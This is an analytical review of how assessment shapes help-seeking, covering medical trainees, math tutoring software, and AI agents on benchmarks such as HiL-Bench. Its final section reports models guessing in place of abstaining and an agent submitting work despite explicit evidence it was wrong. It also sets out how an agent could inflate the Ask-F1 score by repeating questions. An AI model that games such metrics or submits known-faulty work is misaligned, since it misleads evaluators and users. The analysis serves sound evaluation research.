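A larger test concerns a slightly different worry. Australian trainees in general practice see most patients on their own from the start, but they can phone a supervisor during an appointment or bring the supervisor into the room. The patient may then hear them admit that they are unsure.

In *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training*, Sturman, Tapley and colleagues (2020) surveyed 778 general practice trainees, 89% of those eligible. Of these trainees, 19% thought that seeking help worsened patients' impressions of their competence, 25% thought it improved them and 57% thought it made no difference. More than half still preferred to present the case where the patient could not hear, so some trainees may find the conversation uncomfortable even if they don't think it harms the patient's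 impression of them.

*Utilisation of in-consultation supervisor assistance in general practice training and personal cost* (Sturman, Tapley and colleagues) examined whether such beliefs were associated with how often trainees asked for help. Trainees each recorded 60 consecutive consultations, noting whether they had sought help from a supervisor. They had done so in 11.4% of the 47,915 consultations. After adjustment for other differences between trainees, patients and consultations, trainees who thought that asking lowered patients' opinion of them had 1.09 times the odds of asking (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.31). The interval includes 1, which would mean no association.

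If anything, the worried trainees asked for help slightly more often. At the lower end of the interval, they would ask in roughly 10.5% of consultations instead of 11.4%, so a large reduction is unlikely. The result for discomfort is less precise. Trainees who preferred to present cases out of the patient's hearing had 0.90 times the odds of asking, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.05. At the lower end, they would ask in about 9% of consultations.

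Sturman and colleagues suggest that patient safety may outweigh embarrassment, and that trainees may see asking despite discomfort as part of being a professional. This is plausible, but the study compared different trainees and did not measure how complex their consultations were. Trainees with more difficult patients might ask more and also worry more about how they look, which could hide some of the reduction in asking caused by that worry. The records also left out requests made before or after the consultation, so they can't show how many worried trainees waited until the patient had gone.

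### Asking to show that one is safe

The closest evidence that trainees ask for help partly to be seen asking comes from *With a grain of salt* (Sturman, Jorm and Parker, 2020), a study of five small focus groups with 16 general practice trainees in Brisbane. Participants spoke of needing both to be safe and to show that they had been safe. One said that discussing an uncertain case with a supervisor showed this to the supervisor, the patient, the medico-legal system and oneself.

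Trainees described some requests for help that seemed partly meant to protect them from criticism. For instance, they asked about patients who wanted addictive drugs or who normally saw another doctor in the practice. Patients or colleagues might later criticise a decision in these cases, and a supervisor's agreement would make it easier to defend. The researchers interpreted these requests as attempts to pre-empt such criticism.

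Still, the trainee who talked about demonstrating safety was describing cases in which trainees were genuinely unsure. A request can serve both the patient and the trainee's reputation. We cannot tell from the focus groups how many requests trainees made only because others were watching.

One trainee had already decided that a patient should go to hospital when she rang her supervisor and asked him to examine the patient's abdomen. He asked what she thought should happen, agreed with her answer and seemed to question whether he needed to come. He may have thought the call was unnecessary, but she felt she was there to learn and that a second opinion was useful. A consultant scoring the call would have to decide whether it was a mistake for her to check a decision that turned out to be right.

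The groups also described ways of making a request seem smaller. Trainees talked about "having a chat" with the supervisor or getting a second opinion, and asked for a quick look at a patient when they might have asked for an examination. Several said they worried that too many questions would burden supervisors or suggest that they "knew nothing". Some had asked for advice, ignored it and hidden this from the supervisor. In those cases the supervisor could easily have assumed, wrongly, that a trainee who asked for advice was willing to let someone else decide.

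### Why the findings differ

The interviews and the consultation records cover partly different behaviour. All four strategies that Kennedy and colleagues identified can leave the total number of requests about the same. Three change how, when or whom trainees ask, and the fourth is making a careful case for a request. In the Australian records, a confident request with a plan counted the same as an anxious one without a plan. Worry about credibility could therefore strongly affect how trainees word their requests but hardly affect how often they make them.

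Patients may lose confidence in a trainee, but they don't usually decide whether the trainee gets a training post. The Amsterdam residents found it easier to ask colleagues partly because those colleagues took no part in formal assessments. The Australian result concerns patients' opinions, so it doesn't show whether trainees who fear their supervisors' opinions ask for help differently from those who don't. Some trainees in the Brisbane groups were relaxed about patients but still aware that their supervisor assessed and often employed them.

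General practice may also make asking more normal, which would give trainees less reason to disguise their questions. In the Australian survey, 97% of those who answered agreed that their supervisor encouraged them to seek advice during consultations. By contrast, the residents interviewed by Jansen and colleagues said they very rarely talked with supervisors about when to call, and some had worked in departments where they felt constantly assessed.

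The effect of seniority is harder to interpret. Australian trainees asked for help in 14.5% of consultations in their first six-month term and 5.6% in their third. They had presumably become more competent, but they may also have felt they should need less help, and we can't tell from the records how much each contributed. In Amsterdam, juniors wanted confirmation that they were right, while seniors worried more about a lasting reputation for indecision. Yet some of the junior residents Galema and colleagues interviewed had a lot to fear because they did not yet have training posts. What a trainee stands to lose may matter more than years since medical school.

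### What trainees do when supervision is optional

Interviews can show that trainees have reasons to hold back, but not how often they do. To estimate that, researchers would need a record of the times a trainee needed help, thought about calling and decided against it. Even the 216 hours of observation in Canada could not provide this directly, because an observer cannot see a trainee decide not to call.

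Residents may feel assessed in the research interview too. Jansen and colleagues warn that residents might have given socially acceptable answers, since failing to ask for help can endanger patients. The residents maintained that holding back had never interfered with safe care, but the researchers were less sure. They cited an earlier study in which treatment could be delayed when uncertain residents did not seek help. Neither they nor Galema and colleagues collected data on patient outcomes, so the studies cannot show whether the strategies harmed anyone.

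*Asking for help* (2009) provides behavioural evidence from a Boston teaching hospital, where residents could call a specialist service to supervise them during certain procedures. The training programme recommended the service but did not require it. The expert who came to the bedside also completed a checklist evaluating the resident's performance. The checklist covered the procedure and not the decision to call, but residents who called were agreeing to be evaluated.

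Over nine months in 2003 and 2004, 69 residents recorded 191 procedures to insert a line into a large vein or drain fluid from around a lung. They used the service for 79 (41%). Another senior doctor informally supervised 27 of the remaining procedures. No senior doctor supervised the other 85, although a more experienced resident may have helped.

The odds of residents calling the service were about twice as high for patients with three or more other illnesses, which suggests that their requests depended to some extent on the patient's risk. But urgency reduced the odds by more than half, and medicines that raise the risk of bleeding made no clear difference. The researchers had expected less experienced residents to call more, but year of training had no detectable effect. Residents who had never done the procedure before carried out 27 of the 191 procedures, 11 of them without a senior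 doctor's supervision.

The study does not show whether the evaluation caused those 11 cases. Every call to the service came with an evaluation, so no group of residents could get the same help without one. Calling could also take time, and a resident who called about a procedure she had never done before had to take an online course and a short test. Some residents may have been overconfident, or may not have known much about the service.

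Complications occurred in 14% of the procedures that the service supervised and 20% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. Patients whose doctors called the service also tended to have more illnesses than the others. From 2005 the hospital required residents to use the service for all bedside procedures. Residents could then get help without admitting that they needed it, but it was no longer possible to tell from their calls whether they knew when they needed it.

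## What do learners do when help affects a formal score?

Residents in Canada receive marks that depend on how much help they had. In 2017 the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada introduced a training scheme, Competence by Design, in which supervisors repeatedly assess residents on entrustable professional activities (EPAs). According to *Workplace based assessment*, a chapter by Cheung, Bhanji and colleagues in the college's handbook for programme directors, a supervisor watches a resident do a task or discusses it with them afterwards, coaches them, writes comments and rates how much help they needed. The rating scale comes from the Ottawa Surgical Competency Operating Room Evaluation (O-SCORE), which Wade Gofton and colleagues designed for surgery.

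| Mark | Supervisor's statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I had to do" | The resident needed complete hands-on guidance, did not do the task or had no opportunity to do it |
| 2 | "I had to talk them through" | The resident could do the task but needed constant direction |
| 3 | "I had to prompt them from time to time" | The resident showed some independence but needed direction now and then |
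| 4 | "I needed to be in the room just in case" | The resident worked independently but was unaware of risks and still needed supervision |
| 5 | "I did not need to be there" | The resident was completely independent, understood the risks, worked safely and was ready for practice |

Older rating forms had supervisors rate residents as poor or excellent, or as below or above expectations, and each supervisor expected something different. According to Cheung and colleagues, the O-SCORE statements produce more reliable ratings and distinguish junior residents from senior ones. Supervisors also find them natural, because they already think about how closely they need to watch someone.

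But the scale has no separate score for asking well. A resident who needs more help gets a lower mark, whether she recognised the need herself or the supervisor had to step in.

### Whose behaviour the mark records

Cheung and colleagues describe the rating as the assistance a resident *required*. *Reframing the O-SCORE as a Retrospective Supervision Scale Using Validity Theory* (Tavares and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the assistance a supervisor *provided*. *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* also treats such scales as a record of what the supervisor did, which is observable and not just an impression.

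The difference matters when a resident asks for help she didn't need, because the request may lower a mark based on the help she got but should not lower one based on the help she needed. A supervisor knows what help he gave but has to guess how the resident would have done without it. A nervous supervisor who takes over early will tend to give lower marks than a relaxed one, and the lowest mark also covers residents who never got the chance to try.

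Tavares and colleagues point out that every statement on the scale is about the supervisor, the "I" who fills it in. Following Cizek, they separate what a score means from how people use it, and conclude that a score describes one supervisor's experience of one encounter. It is a good starting point for a conversation about what happened, but it does not show how the resident will do next time, so a committee deciding whether to trust her with more needs other evidence too. Tavares and colleagues would drop the common name "entrustability scale" because it suggests that the score shows whether a resident can be trusted with more.

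Suppose a resident's surgical patient has a fast pulse. If she phones the consultant and he talks her through the examination, she has earned a 2 or a 3. If she phones with a sound plan and he simply agrees, he may feel that he wasn't needed and give her a 5. A 5 also requires an understanding of risk, and Cheung and colleagues advise supervisors torn between a 4 and a 5 to consider how well the resident anticipated and reduced it. A generous consultant could therefore credit a well-judged call. The resident might also get a 5 without phoning, if the pulse settles and the consultant hears about it in the morning.

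McMaster University's *Newsflash Entrustment Scale Updated* (2021), a one-page guide to the scale at a Canadian medical school, gives assessors less room to be generous. Its top level is still complete independence. The level below is for a resident with sound knowledge and skill who "needed help with unexpected challenges". Yet most consultants would want a resident to call them about an unexpected challenge. As a safeguard, the guide says that a resident whose handling of risk or safety raises any concern should get no more than a 3.

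The ask threshold from the earlier worked example shows when a resident who cared only about these marks would ask for help. Suppose she gets a 4 for asking about an unexpected problem, a 5 for handling it correctly alone and a 3 for getting it wrong. If her probability of error is p, acting alone earns her 5 − 2p on average, so asking earns more only when p exceeds 50%. If an error earns a 1 instead, the threshold falls to 25%. Both thresholds are well above the 10% that was best in the worked example. If the supervisor notices only half of the errors that would earn a 3 and gives a 5 for the rest, asking earns her less on average unless she is certain to be wrong.

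Real residents care about patients as well as marks, and the steps on such a scale need not be equal. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the incentive the marks create, but not how much it changes residents' behavior.

### Choosing what to have assessed

A single rating is supposed to matter little. A competence committee, not the supervisor, later decides from the trend across many ratings whether a resident has mastered an EPA. Each specialty recommends how many successful observations the committee should look for, so residents need to collect successes. At many hospitals, they have a large say in which encounters count.

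*Motivations for Entrustable Professional Activity Assessment* (Dhami et al., 2024) studied how residents at the University of Alberta used this freedom. Residents there start each assessment themselves, ideally by telling the supervisor beforehand which EPA they want to work on. Afterwards they create an electronic form, which the supervisor completes on the spot or receives by email. Any mark below 5 prompts the supervisor to rate a list of milestones as well, so giving a 5 is less work.

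The researchers interviewed 25 residents between November 2019 and July 2020 and received 107 responses to a two-question survey. Of the 107 respondents, 95 (89%) chose the programme's requirement as their main reason for requesting EPA assessments. Interviewees mostly gave the same reason, though a few wanted to find their weaknesses or improve their technique.

The interview and survey samples add up to 132 people, but the university had only 120 eligible residents, and nobody was supposed to take part in both. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. More residents may have joined the scheme before the survey, or some people may have taken part twice, which would have been hard to detect because the survey was anonymous. Even if 12 of the survey responses were duplicates, and all 12 came from the 95, the main result would hold, with a share of 83 out of the remaining 95 responses, or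 87%.

The wording of the question is a bigger limitation. Residents had to choose between feedback, the requirement and "other", even if they wanted feedback but would never have filled in so many forms voluntarily. On the second question, 31 residents (29%) said the observations were not at all important to their learning, while 39 (36%) called them at least moderately important. Some of those 39 must also have named the requirement as their main reason, since only 12 residents gave a different one.

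Several interviewees worried about what they called gaming the system. One said that residents could "pick and choose your preceptors", meaning the supervising doctors. Another imagined doing a task badly in front of one supervisor, then well in front of another, and sending a form only to the second. This resident admitted that they "would be guilty of it too". The paper does not report how many interviewees described such choices, and the survey did not ask about them, so the paper cannot show how common they were. But Cheung and colleagues list "Residents only seek observations of strong performance" among the complaints that programme directors will probably hear from supervisors.

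Learners don't always choose an assessor to get a better mark, though. *Feedback that Lands* (2023) examines how residents judge the feedback they receive during EPAs, and predicts that they will weigh an assessor's seniority against the kind of feedback they expect. A resident may avoid a supervisor for marking harshly or for never writing anything useful.

When learners choose which encounters to submit after seeing how they went, the record can be misleading even if every mark in it is accurate. If a resident does a procedure twenty times, needs help in ten of them, and submits only the other ten, the committee sees ten marks of 5. A resident who never needed help and submitted ten forms at random would have the same record. In Kane's scheme, the scoring is sound but the generalisation fails, because the encounters in the file do not represent the ones left out.

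### Can selective assessment help people learn?

*Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (2023) reports interviews with 18 residents from 13 training programmes at a teaching hospital in Ottawa. Most were in their second year. The residents were sharply divided over whether EPA assessments were valuable or a burden that got in the way of learning.

Residents whose programmes presented the scheme as "a numbers game" described chasing forms and filling them in for supervisors to sign. They tended to request an assessment only when they had done well because, as one put it, "it doesn’t count if you don’t pass it". This resident thought the completed file would probably give a fair picture of final competence but not of how it developed, because it would not show that the resident had once known only half as much.

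Even asking for an assessment could be uncomfortable. Residents compared it to asking for a favour, especially from supervisors who seemed to think the forms were a waste of time. One resident estimated that supervisors completed about 70% of the forms at least two weeks after the event. By then, residents struggled to connect the comments with a particular patient.

Other residents used the same system differently. One treated a poor rating as a reason to see that kind of case again and get more feedback, despite some frustration. In this resident's programme and others like it, supervisors often offered assessments without being asked, and residents did not believe that missing a few would make them fail. The scale was much the same across programmes, so the difference may have come from how each programme used it. With only 18 volunteers, the study can't separate the effect of the programme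 from that of the resident's own attitude.

The researchers argue that being selective isn't necessarily bad, because a resident who quickly gets credit for the tasks she does well has more time for those she does badly. They think selection does harm only when residents do it to look competent rather than to learn.

This is a reasonable defence of selection as a way to learn. It defends the record less well, because the committee cannot tell from a page of high marks whether a resident spent the time she saved on her weak points. The interviews also do not support the defence very directly, since the resident who went back to difficult cases was seeking more assessment of weak performance, which is almost the opposite of collecting quick successes on easy tasks.

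The Alberta and Ottawa studies show residents gaming assessment by choosing who rates them and on what. Neither study examined requests for help during a task, and a resident can game assessment in these ways without changing any of their calls to consultants.

Still, if help lowers the mark, a resident has most reason to leave out the encounters in which she asked for it. The committee could then see very little asking in the file of someone who asks as often as she should. This may have some benefit, because a resident who can discard an encounter can phone the consultant at three in the morning and not send him a form. If the supervisor decides what gets assessed, as Cheung and colleagues recommend for some assessments, the record would be more representative, but the resident would have more reason not to call. Neither study tested this.

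Supervisors adapt as well. In *Misbehavior or misalignment?* (2025), a study of how people use the EPA forms, some supervisors "half-heartedly" answered questions that didn't apply to what they had seen, because completing the form properly would have taken too long. Others focused more on the written comments than on the scale. *Design and Implementation of a National Program of Assessment Model* (2024) describes programmes in which EPAs became the only thing assessed and the observation form replaced other methods. A mark that depends on help counts for more there than anyone intended.

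### What a hint does to a skill estimate

Tutoring software keeps a complete log of who asked for what, which hospitals rarely have. Ken Koedinger, Vincent Aleven, Ido Roll and Ryan Baker studied help-seeking in Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics program that hundreds of American schools used at the time. It breaks each problem into steps, and at any step a student can enter an answer or request a hint. The first hints explain what to do, and the last one, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer.

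The program keeps a running estimate of how likely a student is to know each skill. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues explain in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* that only the student's first action on a step affects this estimate. A correct answer raises it, and a hint request counts no better than a wrong answer.

The estimate comes from a calculation called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Suppose the program thinks that there is a 50% chance that a student knows a skill. It assumes that students who know it slip up 10% of the time and that students who don't know it guess correctly 20% of the time. After a wrong answer or a hint, the probability that the student knew the skill is

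0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 11%.

The program then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill. If that chance is 10%, the estimate becomes 20%. After a correct answer, the same calculation gives 84%. (These values are only for illustration.)

If a student who has no idea how to do the step asks for a hint first, her estimate falls to 20%. If she guesses first, she has a 20% chance of moving up to 84% and an 80% chance of falling to 20%, which averages 33%. A wrong guess leaves her no worse off than the hint would, and she can still ask for the hint afterwards. In the terms of the earlier example, asking lowers her estimate as much as an error does, so c/L is 1 and the ask threshold is 100%. Koedinger and colleagues note that students may be tempted to enter something before requesting help even when they are essentially guessing.

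In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues list some mistaken beliefs that they inferred from students' logged actions. Two of these are that asking for hints always reduces one's skill level and that making an error is better than asking for a hint. Both beliefs are slightly wrong about the scoring, because a hint requested after an error doesn't lower the skill estimate any further, and an error counts the same as a hint. But a student who held either belief would try an answer first, which was the right choice for her skill estimate.

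Carnegie Learning's *When and why do skills move in a MATHia workspace?* describes a different scoring rule in MATHia, another mathematics program. The only hint that lowers the estimate of a student's skill is the bottom-out hint, and even that has no further effect if the student has already made a mistake on the step. The company wants students to ask for help without abusing the hints, and it lists as a myth the idea that any hint request lowers the estimate.

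This removes the penalty for seeking an explanation, but some of the temptation to guess remains. Going straight to the bottom-out hint lowers a student's estimate, but seeing it after a guess does not, so a student who expects to need the answer has a reason to guess first. Unpenalized hints also make the score a weaker measure of whether students can work independently. If a student answers correctly after two hints, her estimate rises, though she may not have been able to do the step alone.

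### Asking too little and asking for the answer

Researchers who study tutoring software describe two main ways learners use help badly. Help avoidance means not asking for help when they clearly need it, for example after several errors. Help abuse means using hints to get the answer without trying to understand it, usually by clicking through the hints too fast to read them.

Aleven and Koedinger found both behaviours in an early study, which Koedinger and colleagues summarise. After several errors in a row on a step, students who had not yet seen a hint were more likely to try again than to ask for one. When they did ask, they went all the way to the bottom-out hint 82% of the time. Roll and colleagues cite another set of logs in which 30% of students' actions were rapid, consecutive hint requests.

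A student who abuses help by clicking through hints is alone with a computer and wants to finish the problem, so she isn't asking for help to look careful. Some students may learn this way, by going quickly to the answer and treating the problem as a worked example that they explain to themselves. One analysis of tutor logs found that students who spent longer on the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, learned more.

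No experiment that Koedinger and colleagues describe varied how much a hint lowered a student's score, and their findings on "gaming the system", which covers help abuse and systematic guessing, suggest that scoring is not the only cause. Two studies found no evidence that students gamed more if they wanted to perform well rather than learn, and two others found no link between gaming and anxiety. Bored students were about twice as likely as others to start gaming in the next three minutes. In a year of data from middle-school students, differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in harmful gaming, and differences between students for 16%. If the scoring rule was the same in every lesson, it could not easily explain the differences between them.

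### Teaching students to ask well

The group then built the Help Tutor, an addition to the geometry version of Cognitive Tutor that commented on how students sought help. It used a detailed model of good help-seeking, in which students should ask when a step is unfamiliar, when they have no clear idea what to do or when they can't fix an error, and should take time to read the help they get. A student who guessed at a difficult step might get a message suggesting a hint, and one who hurried might get advice to slow down. The Help Tutor never praised students for asking well, which the researchers later regretted.

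They tested it in two classroom experiments, each with a comparison group using the ordinary geometry tutor. The first took place in May 2005, with 60 students according to Roll and colleagues' project page, or 58 according to Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011), *Improving students’ help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*. The second ran from February to April 2006 with 84 students and covered two geometry units a month apart. This time the treatment group also had a classroom lesson on using help, with video examples, and short exercises in which students predicted whether they could apply a new theorem and then checked.

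In the first experiment, the model classified 17% of students' actions as help-seeking errors. Students who made more of these errors improved less at geometry (r = −0.42), so the model was evidently detecting something related to learning.

Students who used the Help Tutor made fewer help-seeking errors. The model that counted the errors also generated the tutor's messages, so part of the reduction could come from following the messages. On the first action at each new step, before any message could appear, students with and without the Help Tutor made similar choices. Koedinger and colleagues take this to mean that students were mostly complying with the messages and had not adopted the habits as their own.

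Another possible explanation, which the experiments did not test, is the scoring rule. Only a student's first action on a step affected her skill estimate. If students were protecting that estimate, advice about asking should have the least effect on that first action.

Some of the change lasted. Koedinger and colleagues write that they did not measure help-seeking in the next unit of the tutor, but Roll and colleagues report data from the month after the second experiment, when students had gone back to the ordinary tutor. Students who had received the extra teaching spent 12 seconds on a hint before asking for the next one, compared with 8 seconds in the other group. They also stopped at a slightly earlier hint on average (2.2 against 2.6), though this difference could more easily be due to chance. The tutor was no longer prompting them with messages, so compliance cannot be the whole explanation.

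However, the treatment group learned no more geometry than the other group. All the students improved in both experiments, and the two groups' results were almost identical. The treatment group also used help no better on paper tests with optional hints built into some of the questions. After the second experiment, those students did give better answers to written questions about what a student should do in various situations, so they knew more about how to ask well.

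Roll and colleagues offer several explanations. Students may have spent longer reading the hints without thinking harder about them. Or poor help-seeking may be largely a symptom. A student who doesn't care about geometry will click through hints and learn little, and making her click more slowly won't make her care. If so, the experiments are an example of causal Goodhart. The help-seeking score predicted learning when nobody was trying to change it, but raising the score did not improve learning.

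LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle*, a page from the research centre that hosted the project, suggests that students may already have had the skills and chosen not to use them. Many students value a correct answer now more than a better understanding later. Interviews by Koedinger and colleagues fit this explanation. Students often agreed with the Help Tutor's comments but disliked receiving them, and they seem to have ignored its advice much as they had ignored the early hints.

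### When software discourages gaming

Baker and colleagues tried to reduce gaming more directly with Scooter, a cartoon character they added to the middle-school mathematics tutor. Scooter looked pleased when students worked properly and increasingly displeased when a detector found them gaming on material they didn't know. If a student got an answer by gaming, Scooter gave her extra exercises on the part she had skipped.

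The researchers compared 51 students who had Scooter with 51 who did not. Classroom observers saw 18% of the Scooter group and 33% of the comparison group gaming, a difference that was only marginally significant. The researchers used observers because the program itself relied on the detector, so judging its success with the same detector could have biased the result. Students who gamed despite Scooter did so almost as often as those who gamed in the comparison group, and there was no sign that they cut back after he reacted to them. His presence may have deterred some students from gaming at all.

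Overall, the Scooter group learned no more than the others. The third of the group who received the most extra exercises learned more than the rest and caught up with them by the final test, but this may have been because of the extra practice rather than because they stopped gaming. Students who received more displays of anger gained nothing from them, and students who encountered Scooter's interventions generally disliked him.

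Koedinger and colleagues compare two other systems. One showed students and teachers a graphic display of gaming, which reduced gaming, including in later units without the display. Its designers did not measure learning. The other gave students advice between problems. It improved their learning, but according to one of its designers, the students changed how they gamed instead of gaming less. A measure that counted only one kind of gaming could have shown a decrease.

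These findings don't apply directly to hospitals. A school student who guesses an angle wrong only sees a message on a screen, and repeated requests for hints don't burden a supervisor. However, the tutoring studies have a complete log of requests and a comparison group, which the studies of residents lack. They also show why a better asking score needs to be checked against a measure outside the scoring system, such as a geometry test.

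### When asking is the right answer

A test can also reward asking for help. In a situational judgement test, candidates read about an incident at work and choose or rank several responses. Suppose the incident involves the patient with the fast pulse, and phoning the consultant earns the most marks. Choosing that answer doesn't wake a consultant who might remember the call when the committee meets. A candidate who learned in a preparation course that calling the senior doctor is usually the right answer can choose it without considering a bowel leak. If every candidate learns this, the question no longer separates those who would recognise the danger from those who wouldn't.

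The same person could then get full marks in the test for saying she would call, and a 3 on the ward for calling.

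## What do AI models learn when asking or abstaining is rewarded?

On most tests, a language model that asks what an ambiguous question means, or admits that it doesn't know the answer, gets zero, the same mark as for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this marking helps to explain why models still invent facts. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

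They imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and Model B guesses. Some of B's guesses are right, so B gets the higher score, and a developer who trains or selects models by score will end up with something like B. They prove that abstaining is never the best response, since a guess might earn a point and an abstention cannot.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, in which a language model grades replies against a rubric, gave partial credit but could rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented details. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a coding agent's repair either passes the checks or fails. On a test like that, an agent that guesses correctly what "inactive" means scores the same as one that made sure.

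### A stated price for mistakes

Their remedy is to print a confidence target, t, in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 means losing 1 point for a mistake. A target of 0.9 means losing 9, which gives the same 10% ask threshold as in the earlier worked example. For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A target of 0 is ordinary marking.

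Some human exams, such as India's JEE, deduct marks for wrong answers, and researchers had already tried such penalties on models. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty. If it is hidden, a cautious model does better under a heavy penalty and a bold one under a light penalty, so no model is best in general unless it is always right. If it is stated, one model can be best at every penalty by adjusting how confident it must be before answering, as instructed. Testers can check this by comparing its error rates at different confidence thresholds. Kalai and colleagues also want the popular tests to change, because a model that does well on a separate honesty test would still lose marks on all the others.

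Kalai and colleagues propose this incentive scheme without a training experiment to support it, and they leave open whether existing models can follow a stated target. The scheme also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Its only alternative to answering is "I don't know". For an agent, this is less useful than asking a question, because the reply may let it finish the job.

### A test that nobody can pass without asking

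In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) present tasks that AI agents need to ask for help to complete. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 300 tasks, half software repairs and half SQL database queries. All come from existing tests whose instructions were originally complete.

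Annotators then removed or muddled information in each task, leaving three to five gaps, which Trinh and colleagues call blockers. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One query asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Annotators had to reject any gap that a competent engineer could fill with a common default, such as retrying three times.

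The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. The tool uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to check each question against a list of the gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Measured against human labels, the model's judgments had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%.

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model could usually pass it when given all the information. Most gaps in the information become apparent only after the agent has started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could only read the task description.

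The main measure, Ask-F1, combines two proportions:

- Precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
- Recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, an agent facing five gaps asks 50 questions and resolves four of the gaps. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

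In the table, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
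| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Pass rates fell partly because of the design, since an agent that resolves three out of four gaps still fails. But the recall figures show that the agents also missed many gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although the typical task had four gaps. Gemini asked an average of 6.6, but only about a third were relevant.

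According to Scale AI's public ranking page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it cannot find something out for itself. Some agents also had evidence that they were going wrong. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort failures by type, one of which was pursuing the wrong goal or making up information. Claude had 20 failures of this type on the database tasks with the asking tool available, and in eight of them it submitted its work despite explicit evidence that the work was wrong.

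These rates go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4 passed 1% of the software tasks, while GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues added later, passed 32% and resolved 55% of the gaps.

### Can an agent game Ask-F1?

The structure of Ask-F1 prevents an agent from gaming it by asking many irrelevant questions, as the 50-question example shows. But precision counts relevant questions rather than newly resolved gaps, so by the published formula an agent can ask about the same gap again and get credit each time. Trinh and colleagues' claim that the structure prevents gaming by asking many questions therefore holds only for irrelevant ones.

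Suppose the agent in the example asks another 150 questions that only rephrase its four relevant ones. Now 154 of its 200 questions are relevant, so its precision is 77%. Recall is still 80%, so its Ask-F1 rises from 14.5% to 78%, even though the agent has learned nothing new and the person has answered four times as many questions.

Repetition can't make up for unresolved gaps, though, so an agent that resolves only one in five can't score above 33%. Trinh and colleagues don't report any model using this trick, and it would matter only if a developer trained or selected models on the score.

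A more serious weakness is that HiL-Bench has no complete tasks. Every task has at least three gaps, so asking nothing is never fully right. An agent loses precision by asking the wrong question, but it is never tested on a task where it should ask nothing. Ask-F1 could not score such a task anyway, because recall would be zero divided by zero. Similarly, a hospital that judged a resident by a night on which every patient was deteriorating could see whether she called the consultant about the right problem, but not whether she could tell when a call was unnecessary.

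Indiscriminate asking can sharply raise an agent's pass rate on these tasks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks under different instructions. One version required the agent to ask, warned that it would fail if it did not, and ruled out relying even on answers implied by the existing code. With these instructions, OpenAI's Codex went from 0.5 questions on average to 4.7, and its pass rate rose from 7% to 53%. Anthropic's Claude Code asked only about one more question than before, and its pass rate was 12%.

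This was a large, real improvement for Codex because the tasks were missing information. But the instruction told agents to disregard what they could work out for themselves, so it would presumably produce several needless questions on a task with nothing missing. The experiment included no such tasks, so it couldn't measure this effect.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model on a reward derived from Ask-F1. The model was Qwen3 32B, an open model that is much smaller than the leading commercial ones. It earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end it earned the share of gaps it had found, so three gaps out of four added 0.75. (A further rule withholds this final reward from an agent that found no gaps, but such an agent's share is zero in any case.)

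If a question has probability q of being relevant, the step reward for asking it is on average

0.3 × q − 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.4q − 0.1,

which is positive when q is above 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 26% on the software tasks, so its questions there would have just about broken even. The final reward lowers the bar. In a task with four gaps, each newly found gap adds another 0.25, and asking then pays whenever the chance of relevance is above about 15%.

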